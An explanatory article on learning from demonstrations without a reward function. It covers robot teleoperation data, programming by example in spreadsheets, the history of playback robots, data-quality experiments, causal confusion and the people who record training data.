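# Learning from demonstrations without a reward: teleoperated robots and programming by example

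## What a demonstration without a reward contains

In learning from demonstrations, a person shows a machine a task by performing it or by supplying a few finished results, and a learning algorithm turns these examples into behaviour or a program. Nobody programs the individual steps or writes down a score that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The approach has developed mainly in robotics and office software.

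In teleoperation, a person controls a robot through a joystick, a headset or a second arm. A factory worker might use a joystick to make a robot arm take a metal housing out of a tray, carry it around a guard post and set it in a fixture, while a computer stores the camera images and joystick commands. After enough repetitions, the arm should do the job alone. In programming by example, a computer finds a program from pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For example, an office worker who wants to turn a column of full names into initials and surnames types "M. Keller" beside "Maria Keller", and the spreadsheet fills in the other rows. Microsoft Excel 2013 brought this to a mass market with Flash Fill, which generates a text-processing program from one or more examples, according to a review article by Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

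The robot operator and the spreadsheet user are both supervisors. The operator supplies demonstrations, which are records of someone doing a task, given to a learner to show it what to do. The spreadsheet user supplies only the result of the work, without the steps.

### What a reward would add

An alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A reward function, $R(s, a)$, computes this score, which measures how good it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, determines which action $a$ the robot takes, or the probability of each action, given what it has observed, $o$. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at the task.

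Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the basic cycle. The learning program observes the situation, acts, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. It uses these stored steps to change its policy, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. With a reward function in hand, a program can compare two ways of doing the job that no human has ever tried. Without one, it can still try things, but the trials carry no verdict.

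A reward function for the arm might add one point for a seated housing, subtract ten for hitting the post, and subtract a little for every second. Whoever chose those numbers would be deciding how much extra time to spend to avoid a scratch. The worker makes that tradeoff dozens of times an hour without assigning it a number.

### Two kinds of record

The data from the factory are a set of $N$ trajectories,

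$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{robot}} = \{\tau^1, \ldots, \tau^N\}, \qquad \tau = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T),$$

in which each action $a_t$ comes from the operator's own policy $\pi_H$, which nobody knows. A trajectory also depends on how the world responds. Its probability is a product of two sorts of factor, the operator's choice at each step and the chance that the arm and the parts then move as they did. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey of the robotics methods, write the dataset with places for the context of each attempt (where the tray stood, say) and, optionally, for a reward. Here the place for the reward is empty.

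The data from the spreadsheet are $n$ pairs,

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{sheet}} = \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)\}, \qquad y_j = f(x_j),$$

where $f$ is the unknown function the user has in mind. In the example with the names, $n$ is 1.

| | Steering a robot | Giving input-output pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | Observations and actions at every time step | Inputs and finished outputs |
| Hidden | The operator's policy and the reasons for each movement | The function, and how the user arrived at the output |
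| Correct generalisation | The task succeeds from new starting points, perhaps by another route | Every other row gets the output the user would have typed |
| Usual number of examples | A few for one skill in a restricted setting; large datasets for policies meant to cope with variety | One or a few |

An input-output example also tends to be stronger evidence than a recorded robot demonstration. If the user makes no typing errors, each input has one right output, so a single pair rules out every program that gives a different answer. An operator steers a little differently each time, so one odd joystick movement may be a slip and rules out very little. Mistakes also have different effects. A wrong answer in row seven of a spreadsheet doesn't change row eight, but when a robot arm drifts to the left, its next action has to be chosen from a different camera image.

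*Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that made a first plan for setting a table from three demonstrations and revised it after seeing more. Current robot policies work from camera images and need far more data. *GHOST* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, credits large teleoperation datasets with impressive generalisation but notes that robot demonstrations remain expensive to collect.

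### Three ways for an objective to be unknown

When a dataset has no rewards, the supervisor usually knows what success looks like but has not written it down. Osa and colleagues contrast games such as Go, which have an unambiguous score, with tasks such as driving a car or tying a knot, which an expert can do well but for which a reward is hard to define by hand. Demonstrations of such tasks carry only part of what the expert wants. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats a first set of demonstrations as evidence about the task features the person attended to while giving them, and collects further, targeted demonstrations for the other features. For example, if an operator has never had to think about a cable behind the bench, their demonstrations provide no evidence of how much the cable matters.

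In a workplace, the objective may belong to whoever set the task. The worker at the joystick follows a process engineer's instruction, and the recordings show the worker's interpretation of it. A worker paid by the piece also has reasons to hurry that the engineer does not share, and an accurate account of the worker's aims would include them. Pooling data makes it even harder to tell whose objective the recordings reflect. Gammelli and colleagues list "who is the expert?" among the design questions for any such system, since the source may be a human operator, an existing control program, historical data or a mixture of several experts.

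Some tasks also have no settled objective until the work is under way. Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, a doctoral thesis on office software, observes that people who carry out a plan in familiar surroundings can watch the effect of each step and change the plan as they go. He wanted to give computer users the same freedom. When they use it, the record of their actions may not fit any single fixed aim. For example, the spreadsheet user types "M. Keller", scrolls down to "Ana Lucia Prado", and only then decides what to do about middle names. Until she decides, $f$ has no value on that row, so there is nothing to infer from the first row.

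These cases call for different remedies. Asking the operator more questions helps if the operator has the answer, but much less if the engineer has it. A user who has not made up her mind needs to see the awkward row before she can decide.

### Three things to learn, and what each one assumes

One use of the data is to reproduce the behaviour. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy to predict the operator's action from the recorded observation. Osa and colleagues state the general aim as choosing the policy that minimises $D(q, p)$, where $q$ describes the expert's behaviour, $p$ describes the learner's, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Someone must choose which features to compare, because the recordings do not specify them.

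Billard and colleagues call this question "what to imitate". In their example, a robot learns to move a chess queen forward from several demonstrations that start with the hand in different places. It treats whatever stays the same across the demonstrations as essential, in this case part of the motion in a plane defined by three of the pieces. This works as long as the operator has varied everything that does not matter. If every demonstration took place under the same lamp, the robot could treat the lamp as essential too. The weights on the features make up a "metric of imitation", which Billard and colleagues describe as a quantitative expression of the user's intentions. The robot uses this metric as a cost function when it reproduces the skill, so it does have a score, derived from the assumption that the features that stay constant are the ones that matter.

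A more ambitious use of demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the demonstrator's aim by inferring a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A robot with a longer reach or a weaker grip than the demonstrator could then pursue the same aim in its own way. This is useful because, as Gammelli and colleagues note, the expert's best policy may not be the best one for a robot with a different body. However, many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any demonstration. The reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. A method needs further assumptions about how well people pursue their aims and which of the tied rewards to prefer.

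With input-output pairs the task is to recover the rule. At least three programs turn "Maria Keller" into "M. Keller":

- the first letter of the first word, a full stop, and the last word;
- the first letter of the first word, a full stop, and the second word;
- the fixed text "M. Keller", whatever the input.

Given "Ana Lucia Prado", three programs that fit the same examples can return "A. Prado", "A. Lucia" and "M. Keller". Singh (2016), in *BlinkFill*, calls examples "inherently an under-specification" and notes that many hypotheses typically fit them. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), the work behind Flash Fill, deals with this by searching only a purpose-built language of text operations, with restricted forms of pattern matching, conditionals and loops, and by ranking the solutions. Both the language and the ranking express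 a prior, a view of how plausible each program is that the designers formed before the user typed any examples.

Some additional examples help much more than others. One more row containing a middle name eliminates at least two of the three programs above, but a hundred more recordings with the tray in the same spot do little to help a policy when the tray has moved. No number of perfect demonstrations can distinguish a reward function from one with every reward doubled, because the same behaviour is optimal under both.

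### From playback to programming by example

Demonstration was the first way of programming industrial robots. *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*, a museum catalogue entry from The Henry Ford, dates George Devol's patent for a programmable arm to 13 June 1961. General Motors installed the first Unimate, the robot based on that patent, in the same year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that the Unimate ran on vacuum tubes and simply recorded a sequence of positions.

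Devol's patent *Programmed article transfer* explains how to teach a machine with a gripping head to unload nine cartons from a pallet. A person moves the head above a conveyor, by hand or with manual controls, and a magnetic drum records a code for the position. The person advances the drum one slot, moves the head over the first carton and records again, then lowers the head, closes the gripper, lifts the carton and so on, recording at each point. In playback, the machine compares the code on the drum with a code from its position sensors and drives the head until the two match. The drum stores the motions but not their purpose. In the patent's warehouse example, a dispatcher's order determines which pallet the machine visits and how many cartons it takes.

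*Robot Programming* (Lozano-Perez, 1983) reports that this was still the most widespread method. Most people called it "teaching by showing", though Lozano-Perez preferred "guiding". A guided program is a list of joint positions with signals for the gripper or welding gun, and it contains no loops, conditionals or computations. In the notation used earlier, it keeps the actions and drops the observations, so the robot does the same thing whatever is in front of it. This was enough for spot welding and painting when feeders delivered every part to the same place, but assembly and inspection needed a robot that could respond to its sensors.

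Robotics researchers began working on this problem in the 1980s and called it "programming by demonstration", though the field later adopted the name "imitation learning". The systems that Billard and colleagues describe from this period recorded the movement of the arm, the forces on the object and the positions of obstacles. They divided the recording into subgoals and turned these into if-then rules with terms such as "close-to" and "grasp-object". The designers had to specify how close counted as "close-to".

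Software researchers were using similar terms for recorded clicks. Halbert's thesis defines programming by example as "Do What I Did", meaning that the system stores the user's commands and can perform them again. His later chapter, *SmallStar*, calls the same thing "programming by demonstration". SmallStar was his simulation of the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons and a mouse. Its record is a sequence of actions, as with a robot driven by joystick, but the user wants a general rule, as with the column of names in the spreadsheet.

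In Halbert's example, a folder holds A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and the user selects the first and last files and deletes them. She may have meant to delete every file ending in .BAS, only those that also begin with A, or everything that begins with A. All three rules select the same files in this folder, but they would give different results if it also held B.BAS or A9.TXT. The user chose the files by a rule in her head, and the demonstration records only which files she chose. Halbert decided against having the software guess the rule. SmallStar recorded each object under a default description, usually its name, and let the user change it afterwards, for instance from "the document named Treaty" to "the first document in the folder". An earlier version asked for the description during recording, which Halbert found distracting and intrusive.

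The two traditions met in *Programming Robots by Example* (1992), which presents ETAR, a system that sampled a robot's path while a user physically led it through a task, then induced a general procedure that could contain loops, branches and variables. In software, some designers stopped recording actions altogether. In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers distinguishes between systems that generalise from a transcript of the user's actions and a wider group that work from examples, many without a transcript. Gulwani's spreadsheet method belongs to that wider group, and "programming by example" now usually refers to work of this kind, in which the user supplies inputs and outputs and the computer finds the steps between them.

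## How steering a robot becomes training data, and what the data miss

A teleoperation recording today stores the robot's movements, as Devol's magnetic drum did, along with the matching camera images and joint readings. Each moment of the recording can serve as a training example for behaviour cloning. The program predicts an action, perhaps as a set of joint angles, and training adjusts the program to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did, as Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). The program learns about the operator only from these records, so it misses anything the operator knew or wanted that doesn't show up in them.

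### One attempt, from hand to file

The worker moving the metal housing might hold a handheld VR controller. Many times a second, a computer reads three numbers for the controller's position, three for its orientation, and the state of the button that works the gripper. Software turns each reading into a target for the robot's hand.

Under an absolute mapping, each position of the worker's hand corresponds to one position of the robot's:

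$$x^{\text{robot}}_t = s\,T(x^{\text{hand}}_t),$$

where $T$ converts the room's coordinates into the robot's and $s$ is a scale. If the worker's hand returns to where it was, so does the robot's. The worker's own reach limits how far the robot can go.

Under a relative mapping, only changes in position count:

$$x^{\text{robot}}_t = x^{\text{robot}}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x^{\text{hand}}_t - x^{\text{hand}}_{t-1}),$$

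where $\alpha$ is again a scale. The worker can disconnect with a button, bring the hand back to a comfortable place and reconnect, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. A joystick controls speed instead. Tilting the stick by $u_t$ moves the arm by $k u_t \Delta t$ in a time step of length $\Delta t$, with $k$ setting the sensitivity, and the arm stops when the stick returns to the centre.

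*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (November 2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, examines in detail how such choices affect the recordings. The team had 207,030 hours of recordings from 20,253 task records to draw on. The paper recommends absolute mapping for long, continuous movements, because each disconnection leaves a pause in the recording, and relative mapping for work in a small space or for operators who often shift position. It supports this particular advice with example recordings but no controlled test.

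Once the robot has a target, software calculates the joint angles that would put the hand there, and the motors start to move. The worker sees the result only after the video comes back. In the AgiBot team's model, the total delay $d$ is a sum of four parts:

$$d = d_1 + d_2 + \max_{j \in B} m_j + d_3.$$

Here $d_1$ is the time to transmit the command, $d_2$ the time to process it, and $d_3$ the time for the picture to return. $B$ is the set of body parts that the task needs, and $m_j$ is the time that part $j$ takes to respond. The formula uses only the slowest part's response time because the parts move at the same time, so a slow gripper sets the response time even if the arm is fast. Timing the software alone can be misleading, because some filters that smooth the worker's hand movements take less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute but make the robot trail the hand by more than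 200 milliseconds.

*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the file is created in a system that lets people steer simulated or real robots over the internet. The operator's phone sends its position and orientation to a server 20 times a second. For a simulated robot, the server keeps the latest command in memory, converts it to the robot's coordinates, advances the simulation one step, draws the new picture and sends it back as compressed video. In parallel, it logs the robot's state, the action and the time. At 20 rows a second, a 30-second attempt produces 600 rows.

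The rows do not show exactly what the operator was responding to. If the video arrives 200 milliseconds late, the image that prompted a command is four rows above that command in the file, and the operator's reaction time puts it even further up. A program that pairs each command with the image in the same row is therefore using an image the operator had not yet seen.

### What different devices capture

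The choice between position control and speed control matters most for quick movements. In *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm with a VR controller and a SpaceMouse, a desk-mounted knob that the operator pushes, tilts and twists to set the arm's velocity. Success rates did not differ significantly on two slow tasks. When the task was to flip an object in a pan, 31.2% of attempts succeeded with the VR controller and none with the SpaceMouse. When it was to pull a sheet of paper from under a bottle, 50.9% succeeded with the VR controller and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse. Flipping needs a sudden turn of the wrist, which the VR controller transmits to the arm but the SpaceMouse smooths into an even motion.

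Everyone used the VR controller first, for safety, so tiredness may have hurt the SpaceMouse results and practice may have helped them. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the VR controller produces better demonstrations, but their evidence only covers how well people could operate each device, because they did not log trajectories or train policies.

A phone is plausibly good enough for steering a robot through simple tasks. Agarwal and colleagues gave each of 12 people two of four devices and asked for five successful attempts at each of four simulated tasks. VR users finished fastest, in 25.6 seconds on average, followed by phone users at 30.0, 3D-mouse users at 31.1 and keyboard users at 46.5. Phone users had to restart least often (29% of attempts, against 42% with VR) and moved most smoothly. With about six people per device, these rankings could easily change. More than 50 inexperienced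 people in nine countries then used their phones to record most of a dataset of 7,510 demonstrations, about 50 hours, in five days. The success rates of policies trained on the phone recordings ranged from 100% for lifting an object to at most 12% for a longer kitchen task.

A leader arm is a second arm, with joints like the robot's, that the operator moves by hand while the robot copies it. Agarwal and colleagues say it gives accurate and intuitive control, and they put the device cost at about $300 for one such system, GELLO, and about $20,000 for another, ALOHA. The operator can instead wear an exoskeleton, which works similarly and can push back against the hand when the robot touches something. Most other devices give no sense of touch. Potter sees this as a reason to doubt that teleoperation will yield good data on dexterous work, such as fitting a cable by feel.

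Recording people without a robot avoids the cost of the machine. People can pick up objects at home with a handheld gripper similar to the robot's hand, or wear head cameras that film them using their own hands. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) describes people in motion-capture suits folding laundry beside rows of robots. These methods capture far more variety, but they don't record the robot's joint readings or commands, and people may make movements that the robot cannot. Video also leaves out force. According to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, phones strapped to people's foreheads did not capture the torque and grip that a robot hand needs, which is one reason companies now pay for recordings from robot arms.

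| Device | Captures well | Loses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick or SpaceMouse | Small, slow adjustments | Sudden movements; rotation is hard to steer |
| VR controller and headset | Natural hand movements, and looking around | Touch; long sessions |
| Leader arm or exoskeleton | Movement joint by joint, and contact if it has force feedback | Portability; some versions are heavy and need careful calibration |
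| Phone | Simple tasks, from many people in many places | Touch |
| Handheld gripper, no robot | Many homes and objects | The robot's joints and their limits |
| Head camera, no robot | Ordinary work at low cost | Force, grip and robot commands |

Comfort affects how much data an operator can record. In nine sessions with each display, the AgiBot team found that people using a flat screen worked an average of about 62 minutes before feeling discomfort, compared with 63 minutes for a 3D screen and 19 for a VR headset. The 3D screen and headset averages each exclude two short sessions as outliers, and including them lowers the averages to about 54 and 16 minutes.

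### How the equipment changes the movement

An operator who struggles with the controls makes movements the task does not require, and the recording includes them. The AgiBot team measured several sources of these unnecessary movements.

Having to switch a single controller between body parts slows operators down. In the basic set-up, operators used hand controllers for everything, so they moved the robot's base, then its waist, then its arm. In a second version, software worked out the waist position from the targets for the hands and head. A third also let operators steer the base and head with a headset. Operators did two tasks 30 times in each version. The median time to pick an item off the floor and place it on a table behind the robot fell from 35.7 seconds to 26.7 and then 16.7, a 53% cut. The median time to wipe two areas of a table fell from 27.0 seconds to 19.3 and then 15.3, a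 43% cut. Practice also makes operators faster. Over five to seven weeks, six operators who used flat screens went from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030.

In a test of delay, operators steered a simulated robot hand to targets of different sizes, ten times per condition. With a 2 cm target, adding 200 milliseconds of delay raised the average time from about 13 seconds to 26, and adding 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62. With the delay, operators overshot the target, waited for the picture to catch up and then moved back. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds made little difference.

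Ordinary position control can cause trouble when a robot has to stay in contact with something. A door handle moves along an arc, but the robot pushes towards the commanded point even when the hinge won't allow it. Compliant control lets the hand give way a little. Experienced operators did each of four tasks 30 times with each kind of control. They never failed with compliant control. With position control they never failed at stacking blocks, but they failed five times at opening a door, six at wiping a whiteboard and four at carrying a box with two hands, all tasks with sustained contact. In sample recordings of the door task, the peak force was 120.5 newtons with position control and 34.6 with compliant control. The team estimates that 18.5% of its recorded hours involve tasks that clearly need compliance, and that another 38.7% involve tasks that would benefit from it.

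The robot's build also matters. A hand may reach a housing from the side but not from above, so the operator has to approach it awkwardly. The team used computer models of 25 two-armed robots to test 64 approach directions at each point in the space around them. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, the humanoid arms could reach at most 55% of the points, and on average only 41% of the approach directions worked. For arms mounted on a table, the figures were 91% and 75%. Letting the shoulder shift by 15 cm enlarged the reachable area by a factor of 3.4 to 5.5. These models ignore collisions, so real robots can do somewhat less.

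### The people who make the recordings

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He works for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells movement data for up to $1,000 an hour. According to the Miami Herald, he moves mechanical controllers to make the arms pour, checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again. Weekday's advertisement for a similar job in Santa Clara, *Robotics Data Collection & Annotation*, offers $35 an hour and requires standing for several hours with equipment attached.

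Much of the work takes place in China, where local governments have paid for more than 40 training centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026). China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026) describes young people at AgiBot's Shanghai centre using VR goggles and joysticks to guide robots through thousands of repetitions of pouring water or grasping objects, under different lights and with different weights. A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 per trainer, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026).

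Only part of a trainer's shift becomes training data. Chen Wenhai, a trainer at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, gets about three and a half usable hours from an eight-hour day and spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials, according to Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026). The average across the centre may be lower. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) reports 70 trainers, 46 robots and about 100 usable hours a day there, or less than an hour and a half per trainer, though "usable" may not mean the same thing in both reports.

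At these rates, robot time is scarce. A centre in Cixi with 40 robots can generate more than 30,000 hours a year, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026), and would need almost seven years to match AgiBot's archive. Video of people can be scaled up much faster. Rest of World reports that the online retailer JD.com and the city of Suqian aim to collect 10 million hours in two years, nearly 50 times the AgiBot archive, partly from residents who film themselves doing chores. It is unknown whether this will produce capable robots. The roboticist Alan Fern told Rest of World that the idea was not crazy but "very unproven".

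Pay for this work is low. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that collectors who need no robot earn about 20 yuan an hour, or 200 a day. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) reports that people who record at home for Longyu Big Data earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month (up to $590). Stay-at-home mothers make up nearly 60% of the company's collection team. Wang Yanan, a former food delivery rider who now collects data for another company, generally earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month and can film more than 200 clips a day in a home. His income drops to about 5,000 when tasks are fewer or harder, which suggests his pay depends on output. The press reports mention daily output but no formal quotas.

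Labor can cost more than computing, even at low wages. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the cloud computing for 1,000 simulated demonstrations costs $1.92 if four people share a graphics chip and each completes 120 demonstrations an hour. The demonstrations take more than eight hours of work, which would cost about $25 at Chinese rates for home recording and almost $300 at the Santa Clara rate.

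### Whose objective the recording expresses

The operator usually does not choose the task. Hu describes a mother of two who receives daily instructions on what to pick up with her gripper, and clients who ask Wang to fold clothes on a bed, beside a sofa and next to a washing machine. The client decides that the clothes need folding, the collector decides how to fold them, and whoever reviews the clips decides which ones to keep. An algorithm designed to infer a single aim from the recordings will therefore find some mixture of these three people's aims.

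When reviewing recordings, Flores deletes the attempts in which coffee spills. Flores told the Miami Herald that more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds make bad data. The remaining recordings contain only clean pours, so they don't show how bad a spill is compared with a slow pour, or what to do after a spill. This matters when a trained policy drifts into situations that the operator avoided.

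The data may not show the purpose of the task. Nobody drinks Flores's coffee, so nothing in the recordings depends on whether it is hot. Gao Bo, who films herself doing chores for six hours a day in Shandong province, told Rest of World that her flat is now spotless from constant cleaning, so many of her videos presumably show a cloth passing over a clean table. A policy could learn the motion of wiping from them, but an algorithm designed to infer the purpose of wiping would have little evidence connecting it to dirt. Labels added afterwards don't necessarily help. At the Hubei centre, according to Emirates247, staff annotate every few seconds of video with phrases such as "turn left" or "extend arm", which describe the movement but not its purpose.

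### A block outside the camera's view

Sometimes an operator has a good reason for an action, but the recording doesn't capture it. The AgiBot team studied this problem with a task in which a robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand and put it in place. The block started outside the robot's field of view. The team made three sets of demonstrations and used each to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. They tested each resulting policy 30 times on a real robot.

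In the first set, the operator stood in the room, could see the block, and reached for it straight away. In the second, the operator had the same view as the robot but already knew where the block was, and again reached straight away. In the third, the operator first made the robot lean over and look, and chose a hand only once the block was in view.

| Demonstrations | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
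|---|---|---|
| Operator sees the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Operator shares the robot's view but knows the location | 53% | 40% |
| Operator makes the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

Choosing between the two arms at random would be correct 50% of the time. The difference between 53% and 100% is much too large to be luck in 30 trials; the team gives a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 percentage points. The improvement seems to come entirely from the choice of arm. If every success used the correct arm, the policies finished the task in 67%, 75% and 60% of the trials in which they chose correctly, so looking first did not improve the grasp itself.

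More recordings of the first two kinds would not have helped, and it is possible to show why. Let $c$ be the side on which the block lies and $o$ the recorded observation before the arm moves. The operator chooses an action $a$ using both, with probability $\pi_H(a \mid o, c)$. The file contains only $o$ and $a$. With unlimited data, the most that behaviour cloning can recover is the average over the hidden cue,

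$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_{c} \pi_H(a \mid o, c)\, p(c \mid o).$$

If the operator always uses the nearer hand, and the picture gives no hint of where the block is, the formula gives one half for each arm. It does not depend on the number of recordings, $N$, so a larger $N$ only makes the estimate of one half more precise. The estimate would typically be off by about five percentage points with 100 recordings and about half a point with 10,000.

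Measuring how often the policy matches the operator can make the average look better than it is. If the block had been on the left in 80% of the recordings, a policy that always used the left hand would match the operator 80% of the time, both on those recordings and on new ones made in the same way, but it would choose wrongly whenever the block was on the right. A different observation does help. After the robot has leaned over, the picture shows which side the block is on, so $p(c \mid o)$ becomes 0 or 1 and the average becomes the operator's actual rule. If the block has dropped out of view by the time the policy has to choose, the policy also needs earlier images.

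Ordinary data collection has the same problem. Flores moves the mug between attempts to add variety, so he knows where it is before any camera shows it. Any operator who stands next to the robot can see around a box that blocks the robot's view. The AgiBot team recommends that operators work only from the images that the policy will receive, preferably on a screen because headsets become uncomfortable. The middle row of the table shows that this is not enough, since an operator can also act from memory. For tasks with hidden objects, the instructions have to tell operators to look for the object with the robot's cameras, even when they already know where it is.

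### Signals that accompany an action without causing it

A recording may also contain a signal that predicts the operator's action but isn't the reason for it, and a policy trained to predict actions can come to depend on that signal. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). For example, a driver brakes when a pedestrian steps out, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the brake is down. Because the light is on in nearly every recorded frame of braking, predicting "brake" from the light is easier than finding pedestrians and scores almost as well on the recordings. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until something else applies the brake, so the car doesn't stop for the pedestrian.

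A policy is more likely to rely on a misleading cue when the recording lacks the one the operator used. The AgiBot team gives the example of an operator who checks a side view before closing the gripper, while the recording has only a front view in which the object is hidden. If the operator always holds the arm still for a moment before closing the gripper, the stillness predicts the closing very well. A policy that relies on it will also close the gripper when the arm has stopped for some other reason, even if nothing is between the fingers.

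The block experiment does not itself demonstrate causal confusion. Policies that chose the right arm about half the time had apparently found no signal to rely on, true or false. Their data lacked the cause, whereas the driving policy's data contain both the cause and a misleading signal that occurs with it, and the policy relies on the misleading signal.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix this problem either. Each further hour of normal driving contains the same link between the light and the brake, which makes the link look more reliable. Designers have to break it, for instance by covering the light or recording drives in which the bulb has failed. This also complicates the advice to record everything the operator could see. An extra camera may supply the missing side view of the gripper, but it may also record a misleading signal like the dashboard light. A designer can't tell which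 has happened from the recordings alone, and has to know something about why operators act as they do.

### Recordings from robots that disagree about zero

Large datasets combine recordings from many robots, and two robots in the same pose may record different joint angles. Each joint sensor has a zero point that someone has to set. If the zero point is off by $b$, the sensor reads $q^{\text{obs}} = q^{\text{true}} + b$, so one robot may record 30° where another records 34°. A policy that predicted absolute angles from the picture alone would be trained to output both angles for the same image. If it minimised squared error and the two robots contributed equally, it would predict 32°, which is wrong for both.

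Recording each action as a change in angle removes the disagreement from the action, because the offset cancels:

$$\Delta q = (q^{\text{true}}_{t+1} + b) - (q^{\text{true}}_t + b) = q^{\text{true}}_{t+1} - q^{\text{true}}_t.$$

The offset remains in the joint readings that the policy receives as input. To measure the harm this does, the AgiBot team trained policies on four mixtures of 100 recordings, adding artificial offsets to some of them, and tested each policy 30 times on a correctly calibrated robot. The task was to take a test tube from a rack, pass it from the left arm to the right and insert it into another rack. The success rates cover only the handover and insertion, which require precision.

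| Training recordings | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 correct | 63.3% |
| 25 correct, 75 with offsets in one direction | 66.7% |
| 100 with offsets in one direction | 26.7% |
| 100 with offsets that average to zero | 20.0% |

The second and third mixtures share 75 recordings, so the 40-point gap between them comes from the other 25. The last row shows that balancing the errors does not work, because each recording still has its own fixed offset, whatever the dataset's average. In a separate test, the team ran a policy on a robot whose zero points differed from those of the robots that collected the data, and all 30 trials failed.

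These results are consistent with each other if what matters is having some recordings that match the robot in use. The team's explanation, that inconsistent joint readings led the policy to rely more on its cameras, is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The confidence interval for the 40-point gap runs from about 15 to 59 points and accounts only for chance in the 30 trials. According to the paper, some of its data-quality experiments relied on a single training run, and another run on the same recordings might give different results.

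### Detours that the policy copies

Delay and poor controls cause awkward movements that persist through training. The AgiBot team trained four policies, each on 100 recordings of a task in which the robot's right arm moves a block and then its left arm moves a block. In three of the sets, recordings with pauses and detours replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the clean ones. On average, the robot's wrists travelled 33% further in these recordings than in the clean ones, and the motion was much jerkier. All of these recordings would pass if the only test were whether the robot had moved the blocks.

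| Share of recordings with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the recordings (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Time the policy took (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

Between the first and last columns, the average path in the recordings grew by 21.5 cm and the policy's by 19.4 cm, so the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance. It kept only about 45% of the extra jerkiness. This may be because averaging over many recordings smooths out a tremor, which goes a different way each time, more easily than a roundabout route that many of them share, but the team did not test this explanation. The policy trained mostly on detours took 29% longer to finish, and its hand reversed direction about three times as often per metre. The paper does not give the number of runs behind its averages,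 so it is hard to judge how reliable the 90% figure is, although path length rises at every step in the table.

One fix is to discard the longer recordings, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their phone data, keeping the half with the shorter paths. This is probably a good rule for tasks in which everything is in plain view. It would have been a bad one for the block outside the camera's view, because leaning over to look also makes the path longer, and a policy trained on recordings without that movement chose an arm at random. Path length doesn't distinguish a movement that finds the block from one that corrects for slow video, so someone who knows why the operator moved has to sort the recordings, or the video has to be fixed before they are made.

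## Copying the operator's actions

Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, in which a program learns from inputs paired with known answers, as programs that label photographs do. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN, a self-driving project that Carnegie Mellon University presented in 1988, among its earliest successes. ALVINN's neural network took in a road image of 30 by 32 pixels and had five units between the input and the 30 outputs that set the steering. The network had fewer than 5,000 connections, yet it drove across North America.

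### What training minimises

Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the network, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, and $M$ for the number of rows in the file. Behaviour cloning looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i).$$

A row adds nothing to the sum if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1. A probability of 0.2 adds 1.61, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

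In one training step, the program draws a batch of rows from anywhere in the file, perhaps 64 of them, and computes the average loss on that batch. It then works out, for every number in $\theta$, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

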